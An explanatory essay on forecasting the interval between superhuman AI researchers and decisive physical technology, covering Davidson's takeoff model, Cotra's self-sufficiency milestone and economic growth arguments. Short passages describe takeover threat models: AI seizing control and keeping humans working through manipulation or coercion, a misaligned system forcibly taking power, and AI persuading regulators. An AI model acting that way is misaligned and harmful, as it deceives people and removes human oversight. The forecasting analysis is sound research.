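# How long from AI that outperforms top researchers to decisive physical technology

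## The two ends of the interval

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) often predict that a few years after AI systems take over AI research, the world will have molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build products by placing atoms or molecules in chosen positions. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, opens with a version of this prediction that also includes Dyson swarms (vast numbers of solar collectors in orbit around the Sun) and spacecraft that travel at close to the speed of light. The essay quotes Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, who expects such technologies "a year or two" after a large population of superhuman AI agents starts work.

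The time between the two events ("the interval") determines how long governments, companies and the public have to react. The *Takeoff speeds report* by Tom Davidson, a researcher who models the effects of advanced AI, lists problems that a fast change creates. Fewer people see clear evidence of danger before the point of no return. Safety researchers have less time to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but cannot yet do great harm. Progress also has less time to spread between companies and countries, which makes it more likely that one of them gains power over the rest.

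Different expectations about speed also underlie disputes over policy. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Cotra said that people who fear a catastrophe expect AI to overturn society within a week to five years, and would like to stretch that to perhaps ten. People who want to accelerate AI expect its benefits to take 50 or 100 years to arrive, and would like to cut that to 35. The host, Rob Wiblin, said the two camps may want a similar pace but disagree about what will happen by default.

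### Takeoff in capabilities and takeoff in the world

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Davidson distinguishes two takeoff speeds. Capabilities takeoff speed is how quickly AI systems improve as they approach and pass human intelligence. Impact takeoff speed is how quickly AI's effect on the world goes from significant to transformative. He calls a change transformative if it is on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, as a tenfold rise in the rate of economic growth would be.

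He measures capabilities mostly by the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020, and "readily" means that firms could profitably make the necessary changes within a year. He measures impact by the time it takes annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP) to rise from 5% to 20%, compared with a recent world rate of about 3%. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had earlier proposed a test that avoids an arbitrary start and finish. Under his test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

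AI capabilities can advance faster or slower than the world changes. Regulation and safety concerns might keep very capable AI out of the economy for decades, so that the world changes slowly despite a fast takeoff in capabilities. Regulation might also prevent almost all economic effects of AI until a misaligned system forcibly takes power, in which case the world would change more abruptly than capabilities did. GDP is an imperfect measure of both speeds. In Davidson's growth model, a shortage of physical capital can limit output, so a rise from 100 billion to a trillion AI workers might increase GDP by much less than a factor of two. Economic signs may appear only long after dangerous capabilities exist.

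Davidson thinks the impact question is probably more important and harder to forecast than the capabilities question. His framework is most reliable for capabilities, and his impact figures omit various possible delays. This matters greatly here because the interval starts with a capability and ends with an effect on the world, so a forecast of capabilities covers only the first part.

### The start: a superhuman AI researcher

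The interval starts with a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), a term from AI 2027, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025. Its supplement on what follows once AI can do the coding, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), defines a SAR as an AI system that can do the job of the best human AI researcher 30 times faster. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies of the system as it has human researchers. The speed refers to finished work, so a project that takes the top researcher a month takes the AI a day, whether or not it "thinks" 30 times as fast. The copies must also be varied enough in expertise to match top researchers in other specialities.

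On paper, a company with 1,000 researchers would gain the labour of 900,000, all as good as its best. Experiments would still have to wait for computing power, so research would speed up by less than 900 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that algorithmic progress would be about 25 times faster.

In December 2025 the same forecasters loosened the definition. The SAR in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) no longer has to meet either factor of 30. It only has to match the productivity an AI company would have if all its human researchers were as skilled as the best. Two forecasts that both count from "the SAR" can therefore have different starting points, and the newer definition gives the earlier one. The table lists the newer set of milestones.

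| Milestone | What the AI can do | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace the whole coding staff of an AI company | Coding for AI research |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Match the best human researcher and make all human researchers obsolete | AI research |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceed the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median | AI research |
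| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | At least match top human experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Exceed the best humans by twice the gap between the best and the median professional | Virtually all cognitive tasks |

An automated coder lacks what the forecasters call research taste, the ability to set directions, select experiments and learn from their results. Human scientists therefore still decide what to try, and large teams of agents carry it out. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to master coding first because data on it is plentiful and a program's success is easy to check. They allow that the first superhuman coder may also be a full SAR, if coding is the last skill AI lacks.

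The forecasters define the "twice the gap" rule exactly for the superintelligent researcher. They measure skill in standard deviations of the human distribution, *s*, and require that *s*(AI) − *s*(best) = 2 × [*s*(best) − *s*(median)]. If the best researcher at a company stood three standard deviations above the median, the AI would have to stand nine above it.

Top-human-expert-dominating AI, a term that Cotra credits to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, could fully automate 95% of the jobs that Americans do remotely, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. In every field, including virology, it would be better than the best human experts at the computer-based part of the work.

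A SAR need not know any virology, chemistry or robotics. AI research suits automation unusually well because its experiments run on computers, its results are numbers, and the companies that would train the AI already have the records. Chemists and roboticists, by contrast, work with materials and instruments, and rely on know-how that nobody has written down. Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, argued over this point in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, using semiconductor factories as the example. Lee asked what would happen if everyone in the industry disappeared and left behind the machines and the textbooks. He thought it quite possible that the rest of humanity would need decades to restart production, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know which settings a particular machine needs.

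Cotra replied that companies will train AI on that knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she adds that the AIs produced by automated AI research would probably need orders of magnitude less data to learn a new skill, including operating robots and manufacturing chips. If she is right, expertise in other fields follows soon after the SAR, whereas if Lee is right, AI will for a time excel at improving itself but remain mediocre at laboratory work. The AI Futures Project's model cannot settle the disagreement, because the project calls its conversion from AI research skill to general skill "very rough".

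### Three candidates for the end

Discussions of the far end often treat three different events as one: the arrival of a specific technology, AI self-sufficiency, and a decisive advantage over all rivals.

A specific technology, such as nanotechnology or a Dyson swarm, is the easiest endpoint to picture, but a poor one to use. A laboratory that could assemble a few molecules to order would have a form of nanotechnology but no power over anyone. A country able to build a Dyson swarm would probably have overtaken its rivals long before finishing it.

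In January 2026 Cotra proposed self-sufficiency as a clearer milestone than "artificial general intelligence". She means a set of AI systems that, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots that sustain them, could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. To keep running, the AIs would have to repair and eventually replace everything they run on. To multiply, they could at first run more copies on the same chips, but once those efficiency gains ran out they would have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips and build new power sources. To keep growing, they would need substitutes for whatever ran short, and protection against dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

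The definition requires deployment as well as ability. AIs that could run every power plant do not qualify while people still run the plants and the robots needed to replace those people do not exist. Cotra counts this as an advantage, because she expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their operations as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the industry by more than a couple of years. She also expects a period in which AIs do most of the work, many robots are in use, and nobody knows whether the few humans still involved could be replaced. She is interested in the milestone because of the risk of extinction, since AIs that killed everyone before they could sustain themselves would not survive either.

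The remaining candidate is a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as a lead in technology and other respects large enough for "complete world domination". Its holder might overpower everyone else by force or outgrow them.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Davidson examined the peaceful route in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He asked whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone.

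Ordinary exponential growth does not allow it, because an economy eight times the size of another stays eight times the size if both grow at the same rate. Davidson's argument depends on growth that speeds up as an economy expands. He thinks this is plausible once machines can do both mental and physical work, because output can then buy more labour, which produces more output. He illustrates it with the formula *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is an economy's starting output and *k* is a constant. The growth rate equals *k* times current output, so a bigger economy grows faster. If *k* is 1 and two economies start at 2 and 1, by *t* = 0.4 they have reached 10 and about 1.7, and the ratio between them has risen from 2 to 6.

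Trade complicates this because countries that trade with each other grow as a bloc. The United States, with about a quarter of world output, would fall behind the rest of the world if the other countries traded among themselves. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can pull away. Davidson finds it plausible that a leader could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar increase would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

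No country can make everything it needs. Without the Dutch company ASML, whose machines print advanced chips, American firms would have to rediscover its methods. Davidson does not think this dependence changes the outcome. If a break in trade cut every country's output to a third, a country with most of the world's output would still have most of it, and an economy that doubled every year or faster would soon recover the loss.

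Davidson takes copying much more seriously. Followers can buy a robot and take it apart instead of making the discoveries themselves. Most of the world's factories and workers also lie outside any one country. Competing American AI companies would want to sell their systems' advice to German manufacturers, for example, and the new robots would then be in Germany. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest, but only through a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading, and he does not know whether it would make that effort. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replied that leaks would become rare once AIs did the research, because no human would hold the secrets. This argument works better against spying than against the copying of exported robots.

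A coalition that outgrows everyone else also sets a precedent for its own members. If 51 people out of 100 with equal shares can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and everyone can foresee this. A single country can avoid this problem more easily than an alliance, because its government can stop half of its economy from breaking away.

A country with a temporary lead in technology might make its advantage permanent by claiming resources in space. Only about a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country that claimed the rest while it was ahead would stay ahead even after others had copied its technology. Davidson leaves open whether a country with, say, 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of those resources.

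Davidson thinks it is possible but unlikely that a single company could do the same. In his example, the company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before a rival catches up. Its capital would have to double every month to pass the $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. He sets aside the possibility that other countries would go to war to stop the leader, so his conclusions are about what is economically possible.

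### Cases that separate the three

A self-sufficient AI population could still be weak. Cotra's definition requires only that it could survive and grow if humans vanished. A small, slow colony of data centres, workshops and robots might meet that definition, and an ordinary army could still destroy it. Cotra distinguishes barely self-sufficient AI from a much later condition, in which humans contribute nothing useful to any physical goal and every country depends on a fully automated military. At that point, she writes, AI systems could take over trivially if they wanted to.

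Now suppose a country outgrows the world with ordinary factories. It has no nanotechnology, but it has so many robots, solar panels and chip plants of familiar kinds that its rivals' output no longer matters. Anyone waiting for an exotic invention would miss the event. Human owners could still be in charge, and people could still do some of the work, so the country's AI might not be self-sufficient either.

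An AI might also gain control without any new technology. Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and hold it securely while still depending on humans for key physical tasks, using manipulation or coercion to keep them working. Because AI could take control before anyone builds decisive technology, the interval is at best an upper limit on how long people have to react.

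Defining the end of the interval by what a capacity lets its holder do works best for these cases. A decisive physical technology is the first technology or industrial capacity that could let its holder overpower or outgrow everyone else. It might be nanotechnology or a very large robot industry. The definition excludes an AI takeover through persuasion, which needs a separate forecast.

### How the end point moves the date

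Cotra warns that, for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. She grades the automation of any sector by what would happen if its human workers left. At *adequacy*, AIs could produce something on their own, however little. At *parity*, losing the AIs would slow the sector more than losing the humans. At *supremacy*, output would rise without the humans, as in chess, where a human partner now hinders a computer. She applies the three grades to AI research and to AI production, the chain of chip factories, equipment makers and power plants that makes and runs AI. "AI that can build AI" could mean any of these six milestones. She guesses that AI research alone would take a couple of years to go from adequacy to parity and up to another year to reach supremacy, with the production milestones still to come.

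The choice of end point makes an even larger difference in Lee's views. He thinks an AI could in theory run a whole society, with people wearing cameras and earpieces and following its instructions, a decade or longer before robots could do everything those people do at a reasonable cost. Cotra asked whether a thousand human helpers might be enough. Lee thought it would take tens of millions, because someone has to be at the mine in Chile and someone else has to climb the telephone pole. Cotra gives better than even odds of full self-sufficiency within ten years, while Lee's median is 50 years. The gap between Lee's own two milestones is separate from that disagreement.

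### Software, physical research and build-out

The work between the two ends has three parts. In the software stage, AI improves through better algorithms on existing chips. Physical R&D is research that needs experiments, instruments or prototypes. Build-out is the construction of factories, machines and power supplies on a scale large enough to matter. Kokotajlo and Lifland concentrate on software because developers can apply a better algorithm almost immediately, whereas a better hardware design takes a long time to mass-produce.

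Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes how physical production could grow once robots and factories can make more robots and factories. In its account, this growth starts after the rapid improvement of AI software and is slower, because physical tasks are harder to automate than cognitive ones. It has three phases: AI-directed human labour, autonomous robot factories, and finally nanotechnology. Cotra allows that superintelligent systems in a data centre might instead direct humans and robots in laboratory research and develop tiny self-replicating machines without first needing a large robot industry.

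The three parts may overlap, which would make the interval shorter than their sum. Cotra expects companies to automate the software and the physical side in parallel, and points out that they are already trying. AI can also advise workers in existing factories while its own algorithms are still improving. But overlap saves no time when a factory has to wait for a design and the design has to wait for an experiment. The end point also affects which part takes longest. A country that outgrows its rivals with familiar robots needs little new science but a lot of construction. The laboratory route to self-replicating machines needs a lot of new science but much less construction if the machines can copy themselves.

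## What economic models of takeoff calculate

Economic models estimate the speed of takeoff by treating AI as an input to both production and research. Tom Davidson built one of these models in 2023 and summarized it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. It estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to perform a fifth of cognitive tasks to being able to perform all of them, which he calls capabilities takeoff. The median in his simulations was about three years. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, an essay in the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, compares this kind of progress to skiing down Mount Everest, which can be gradual and continuous but still fast and terrifying.

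The model basically estimates the length of takeoff by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more training resources are needed for AI that can do every cognitive task than for AI that can do a fifth of them. The speed is how quickly developers' training resources grow. Most of the model is about the speed, because AI increases it by doing part of the research.

### Effective compute and the 10,000-fold gap

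Davidson measures the distance in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. He counts computing power in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. For the largest training run in the world at any given time,

*effective compute* = *software* × *FLOP per dollar* × *dollars spent*.

Effective compute is the product of software, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent. If one operation with new algorithms achieves as much as ten did in 2020, software has risen tenfold, which raises effective compute tenfold. Because the three quantities multiply, their growth rates add: *g*(effective compute) = *g*(software) + *g*(FLOP per dollar) + *g*(dollars spent).

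Davidson assumes that experts could have trained human-level AI with the ideas of 2020 if they had had enough computing and two to five years to experiment with it. By human-level AI he means AI that does practically every cognitive task as well as a human professional. His median guess for the computing required is 10³⁶ FLOP, about 300 billion times a training run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that developers had already completed. Better algorithms reduce this amount, but the model leaves out the discovery of an entirely new approach to AI.

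He guesses that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks would need 10³² FLOP, which leaves a 10,000-fold gap. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post that accompanied the model, he explains that he interpolates between the two amounts to estimate what AI could do at each stage.

The evidence for the size of the gap is weak. Training the language model GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computing as training GPT-2. Davidson compared what the two could do and guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about 100,000-fold. Comparisons between brains suggest a smaller gap. Among humans, a 10% larger brain is associated with about five more IQ points. Davidson extrapolated this "heroically" to 120 points for a brain ten times as large, which seemed to him enough to cross the gap. A model ten times as large might need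 100 times as much computing to train, which would make the gap about 100-fold. Human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and chimpanzees perhaps could not do 20% of human cognitive tasks even if evolution had optimised them for it. This comparison suggests the gap might be as small as tenfold.

The main objection to the brain comparisons is that they place all intelligence on a single scale. AI has large advantages at some tasks, because it can memorise huge amounts of information and work without sleep, and because some tasks have far more training data than others. It might therefore automate a fifth of cognitive work long before it could do the rest. As a historical parallel, Davidson suggests that people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, with methods that are far from able to automate all of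 them.

Davidson also gives a reason the gap could be narrow. The tasks in a job depend on each other, and firms usually take decades to reorganise work so that a machine can do some of it. They will not have time if takeoff lasts only a few years, so AI that can take over a fifth of tasks without reorganisation may have to be nearly good enough to replace the whole worker. He considers a gap of anywhere from ten times to 100 million times plausible.

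### How automation raises output

To calculate what partly capable AI contributes, Davidson adapts a standard economic model in which output depends on many different tasks. If all tasks have equal weight, a simple version is

*Y* = [average of *xᵢ*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*).

Here *Y* is output, *xᵢ* is the amount of work done on task *i*, and *ρ* (rho) measures substitutability, or how well extra work on one task makes up for a shortage on another. If *ρ* is 1, an hour of work on any task is as good as an hour on any other. As *ρ* falls further below zero, the scarcest kind of work limits output more. Davidson's best guess is −0.5, which means tasks are rather poor substitutes for each other.

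Suppose AI takes over half of all tasks. The people who used to do them move to the other half, where each task now gets twice as much human work. If AIs also double the work done on each of their tasks, output doubles. If AIs can do practically unlimited work on their tasks, output rises further but reaches a ceiling, because human work on each remaining task has still only doubled. For an automated share *x*, the ceiling is 1/(1 − *x*)^(1 − 1/*ρ*) times the original output. With *ρ* at −0.5, the exponent is 3, so automating half the tasks can raise output to at most eight times its original level.

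The same calculation gives a gain of 1.25 to about 2 times when AI automates 20% of tasks, and 4 to 64 times when it automates 75%. Most of the acceleration therefore comes late, when few human tasks remain. Davidson applies the same reasoning to AI research. He thinks that by the time AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks across the economy, it will have automated 20% to 40% of the tasks in AI research, which would speed up that research by 1.3 to 1.8 times.

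Physical capital puts a separate limit on output. Davidson assumes that machines and equipment do a fixed share of tasks that neither people nor AI can take over. In a simplified calculation where capital does a share *a* of all tasks and its quantity does not change, unlimited work on the other tasks can multiply output by at most *a*^(1/*ρ*). With *ρ* at −0.5, the maximum is 6.25 times the original output if capital's share is 40%, and 100 times if it is 10%.

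Davidson's own "wild guess" is close to these two illustrative results. He guesses that with unlimited human-level AI but no new capital, GDP would rise about sixfold and research on computer hardware would go about 100 times faster. The *Takeoff speeds report* puts the limit on the GDP increase at about fourfold in a footnote. In software research, the scarce physical input is the computing power needed for experiments.

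### Research in which ideas get harder to find

The model also has to convert research effort into better algorithms and chips. Davidson uses what economists call a semi-endogenous growth model, in which each further improvement takes more effort than the last. In plain notation,

*A* = *c* × *Q*^*r*.

*A* is the level of technology, either software or FLOP per dollar. *Q* is accumulated research effort, and *c* is a constant. The exponent *r*, the return to research, is the number of times technology doubles each time accumulated research doubles. Davidson fitted the formula to historical data and got an *r* of about 5 for hardware and 1.25 for software. Whether AI could keep speeding up its own improvement without new chips depends partly on whether *r* for software is above 1.

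Technology grows each year at a rate of *r* × *R*/*Q*, where *R* is that year's research and *Q* is accumulated research. If research effort stays the same every year, *Q* keeps rising and progress slows, so steady progress requires growing effort. In software, accumulated research must increase by about 74% for every doubling of efficiency.

This is also why a sudden rise in spending on hardware research takes so long to have its full effect. The new money is small at first compared with everything the industry has already spent. Accumulated spending had recently been growing by about 5% a year. Davidson calculates that if annual spending started growing by 17% a year, accumulated spending would take about eight years to start growing by more than 10% a year.

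Davidson also includes a penalty for working in parallel, because researchers get in each other's way. Ten times as many researchers therefore make less than ten times as much progress. The same penalty applies to AI labour, which matters a great deal when there are suddenly millions of AI researchers.

### Investment and the feedback loop

Davidson assumes that investment changes when the world "wakes up" to the value of AI, which he assumes happens when AI can readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks. From then on, the labour and equipment for hardware research grow by about 17% a year, up from about 4%. Human labour in software research grows by 25% a year, up from about 20%. World spending on AI chips doubles about every three years.

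Developers can also put a larger share of the world's chips into a single training run. Davidson assumes that this share triples every year until it reaches a limit. He estimated that the share could still grow 1,000- to 10,000-fold when he wrote, but that only 10- to 100-fold growth would remain by 2030. Until the share reaches its limit, effective compute can grow very quickly even if technology doesn't improve.

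The simulation then runs in short time steps. At each step it calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and the share of tasks that AI trained with that much compute can do. AI working on those tasks raises GDP and speeds up research on software and hardware. Higher GDP means more money for chips, and the research increases the effective compute each dollar buys, so the next training run is larger and its AI automates more tasks. Epoch AI programmed the model and put a version online where users can change the assumptions.

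### From eight years to three

Davidson reached his median of three years in stages, which show how much each part of the model contributes. A simple calculation with no AI automation gives eight years, because effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year and must grow by four orders of magnitude in total. The full model includes more bottlenecks, which lengthen this to about 12 years. Automating research and production then shortens it to about five, so AI's contribution to its own development speeds up takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

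Davidson ran 10,000 simulations, each with values drawn from the ranges he considered plausible. He excluded combinations that implied AI could already automate much more than it did. This reduced the median gap from a factor of 10,000 to about 2,000 and the median takeoff to about four years. Allowing for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work shortened the median takeoff by another year. The table gives the results for simulations that reach full automation by 2100.

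| Percentile of simulations | Years from 20% to 100% of tasks in the whole economy | Years from 20% to 100% of tasks in software and hardware research |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 14.6 |

The figures for research are higher because the count starts earlier. By the time AI can do 20% of tasks across the economy, it may already have automated most of the work in AI research. Davidson's personal estimates have the same median of three years for the whole economy but a wider spread, from 0.3 years at the 10th percentile to 20 years at the 90th, because he gives extra weight to sudden jumps in ability, which would shorten the time, and to ordinary delays, which would lengthen it.

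### Which assumptions move the result

In the sensitivity analysis, Davidson moved one parameter at a time from a value that slows takeoff to one that speeds it up. The amount of computing needed to train human-level AI mattered most, followed by the gap, the penalty for working in parallel, the returns to software research, and finally the ease of automating AI research and the substitutability of tasks. An unnamed reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, however, called the gap the most important parameter.

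Lower training requirements shorten takeoff in two ways. They limit the size of the gap, which cannot be larger than the distance from current AI to human-level AI. They also bring human-level AI sooner, when developers are still using only a small share of the world's chips for their largest training run and can increase that share quickly. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from 10³⁶ to about 10³¹ FLOP, the median takeoff fell from 2.9 years to 1.7, and the 90th percentile fell from 12.5 years to 6.1. In his own forecast, the same change raises the probability of a takeoff shorter than a year from about 25% to about 40%.

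If the training requirement for human-level AI stays the same, a wider gap lengthens takeoff but makes human-level AI arrive sooner, because AI that can do 20% of tasks arrives earlier and has more time to speed up research.

The length of takeoff in years is the gap divided by the yearly growth in effective compute, both measured in factors of ten. If the gap is 10,000 times and effective compute grows by about 3.2 times a year, which is half a factor of ten, takeoff lasts 4 / 0.5 = 8 years. If the gap is only 100 times, takeoff lasts 2 / 0.5 = 4 years. With the original gap and fivefold growth a year, which is about 0.7 factors of ten, it lasts 4 / 0.7 = 5.7 years. With hundredfold growth a year, it lasts 4 / 2 = 2 years. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson expects effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff and says the growth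 could be a hundredfold.

| Gap in effective compute | Growth of 3.2 times a year | Growth of 5 times a year | Growth of 100 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 4 years | 2.9 years | 1 year |
| 10,000 times | 8 years | 5.7 years | 2 years |
| 100 million times | 16 years | 11.4 years | 4 years |

Assuming constant growth is a simplification. For a gap of 100 times, Davidson gets two to three years even without AI automation, because developers can cross much of such a small gap by moving more chips into one training run. But the table shows why the forecasts vary so widely. Nobody has measured the gap, and the values Davidson allows for it range from one to eight factors of ten, which changes the length of takeoff eightfold at any given growth rate.

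### Objections to the parameters

Several of Davidson's assumptions are easy to dispute, and he questions some of them himself. He assumed that algorithms double in efficiency every 2.5 years. Most measurements in particular fields of AI showed a doubling every one to two years, but he expected slower progress in the algorithms that matter for human-level AI. A faster rate would shorten takeoff and bring human-level AI forward by two to five years.

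Spending may also turn into progress more slowly than the model implies. New researchers can take years to reach the cutting edge, especially in hardware, and the supply chain for AI chips is too complex to expand quickly. Davidson replies that there is plenty of room for growth. AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world GDP, while annual spending was about $100 billion on AI hardware research and about $20 billion on software research. Gains that large would give companies a reason to spend more, but they would not remove the shortage of trained people.

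The model assumes that ability rises smoothly with effective compute, but a single breakthrough could cross even a wide gap at once. Davidson finds the specific arguments for such a jump unconvincing. He puts the chance at about 6% that, somewhere around human ability, AI will jump ahead by more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. He also expects takeoff to last about 30% longer than in the simulations because of frictions the model leaves out, such as delays between developing an AI system and using it, and possible shortages of training data.

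Leaving delays out of a model is a smaller problem for AI companies than for the rest of the economy. A company speeding up its own research faces little regulation and has no customers to reassure, so Davidson expects AI's effect on AI research to stay close to its abilities. He does not expect the same in the wider economy, where anyone building new physical technology has to find workers, materials and permits.

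### Where the three years end

Davidson's three-year takeoff ends when AI could replace all human cognitive work. The interval from superhuman AI researchers to decisive physical technology may start somewhat before then, because AI research is probably easier to automate than the rest of the economy. The two periods may therefore overlap a little, but most of Davidson's takeoff happens before the interval starts. The three-year figure doesn't support a forecast that nanotechnology will follow superhuman AI researchers by three years.

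Davidson thinks AI would go from human level to superintelligence in less than a year unless people deliberately slow it down. Software efficiency was already doubling roughly every year through human effort alone. Enough copies of human-level AI could run to increase software research labour more than tenfold, and he expects the first doubling after that to take a month or less. He acknowledges that a need for large experiments, or for training runs that last months, could slow this down.

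This estimate still measures what AI can do, and Davidson's estimate for its effect on the world is much longer. If AI is aligned, meaning that it does what its developers intend, he expects its use to take about ten years to spread from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%. New technologies usually take decades to have a noticeable effect on growth, people whose jobs are at risk will resist, and governments will hesitate to hand decisions to machines. Superhuman AI might shorten the delay by persuading regulators.

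Without such delays, the model produces very rapid economic growth. Ten years before full automation, the median doubling time of world output in the simulations is 21 years. It falls to 2.4 years two years before full automation, and to 0.7 years one year before. Davidson warns that these rates are very probably too high. They also should not be used as evidence about physical technology, because they describe an economy in which every factory and office adopts new AI at once.

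### What growth models can add after full automation

A growth model can estimate when GDP will grow by 30% a year, or when AI will produce more cognitive work than ten billion people. Davidson says it cannot predict when AI will become superhuman at persuasion or able to kill everyone. It also cannot predict when nanotechnology will be developed, because its equations don't represent particular inventions. Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) had already objected to using GDP to measure this kind of progress.

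One useful clue in the equations about the period after full automation is that physical capital limits output. Davidson's median assumptions imply that about ten trillion copies of human-level AI could run by the time anyone trained the first. Even so, he guesses that output would rise only about sixfold until people or machines built more capital or improved the technology. From then on, output growth depends mainly on how quickly factories and equipment multiply and how much research improves them.

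*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) distinguishes automating production from automating research. In a simple case where machines can do all the work in production, output is *Y* = *A* × *K*, where *K* is the amount of capital and *A* is now how much a unit of capital produces in a year. The economy then grows at the rate *s* × *A* − *d*, where *s* is the share of output that it reinvests and *d* is the share of capital that wears out each year.

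Suppose capital produces a third of its own value each year, the economy reinvests half of its output, and 5% of capital wears out. Output then grows about 12% a year, doubling in about six years, and growth stays at that rate unless technology improves. If research doubles output per unit of capital (*A*), growth rises to about 28% a year and output doubles in about two and a half years. Automating production alone can therefore raise growth to a higher, steady rate, but growth keeps accelerating if research continues to improve technology. If only research is automated and production still needs human workers, whether growth keeps accelerating depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

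This moves the question from AI to *A* and *K*. The formula treats capital as uniform and available as soon as someone pays for it. Real factories need particular machines in a particular order. Input-output models represent this by tracking what each industry buys from the others. The formula also treats a doubling of *A* the same whether it comes from better scheduling in existing factories or from a machine that assembles products atom by atom.

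Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE, 2025) improves on Davidson's treatment of investment. Like Davidson's model, it connects effective compute to the share of tasks that AI can do, and the automation of tasks to economic growth. Davidson, who called his assumptions about investment "hacky", sets the growth of spending by hand. GATE instead calculates how much it is worth investing given the expected returns, and includes extra costs for expanding quickly.

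The GATE model does not go much beyond full automation. In a review, Ryan Greenblatt objected that it leaves out superhuman performance and ways of getting around today's chip factories. Both omissions matter most in the period between AI that outperforms top researchers and decisive physical technology. An AI that designs a production line no human could design contributes more than an extra human-level worker, and a model based only on the number of workers AI replaces does not capture the difference. If AI could also find a way to make computers without today's chip factories, the time needed to expand those factories would no longer limit the supply of computing power.

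Davidson's return of 5 for hardware research comes from decades in which engineers improved chips and the factories that made them step by step. People who expect nanotechnology soon after superintelligence raise a related objection, that superhuman AI could turn theoretical research directly into a new way of manufacturing, without the usual industrial development. Computing power would then take off somewhat later than a smooth forecast suggests but rise much faster, with manufacturing perhaps going straight from modern chip factories to taking the Moon apart for materials.

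Even people who find such models useful may accept that the models stop applying once AI is strongly superhuman. That limit is reasonable because no historical data show what research by such systems would achieve. Beyond it, the models support neither slow nor fast forecasts. To claim that nanotechnology would take one year, or twenty, a forecaster needs to know how many experiments it requires, how long each takes, and which ones AI could replace with calculation. Davidson's equations include none of this information.

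## Why growth rates do not date a technology

When Paul Christiano proposed his doubling test in 2018, he predicted a slow takeoff, with a four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling. He also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. At 3% annual growth, world output doubles in about 23 years. It doubles in eight years at about 9%, in four years at about 19%, in two years at about 41%, and in one year at 100%.

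"Slow" is therefore relative. AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, compares Christiano's definition with Nick Bostrom's, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries and a fast one lasts minutes to days. Christiano's slow takeoff could take only a few years. When AI Impacts tested the doubling rule against estimates of past output, it found apparent exceptions between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, around when agriculture began. Christiano doubts those estimates, which are based mostly on guesses about population.

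He chose output because he thought it would track other large effects of AI, including military advantages. But knowing when growth will take off is not enough to date a decisive technology. GDP measures the market value of what an economy produces, and a decisive technology can exist before anyone sells it widely.

### Yudkowsky's objections and Christiano's replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, criticized Christiano's forecast in a written exchange with him in September 2021. Yudkowsky expected world output to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly ended the world. Christiano was less certain of his own view. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay in Astral Codex Ten, reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three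 chance.

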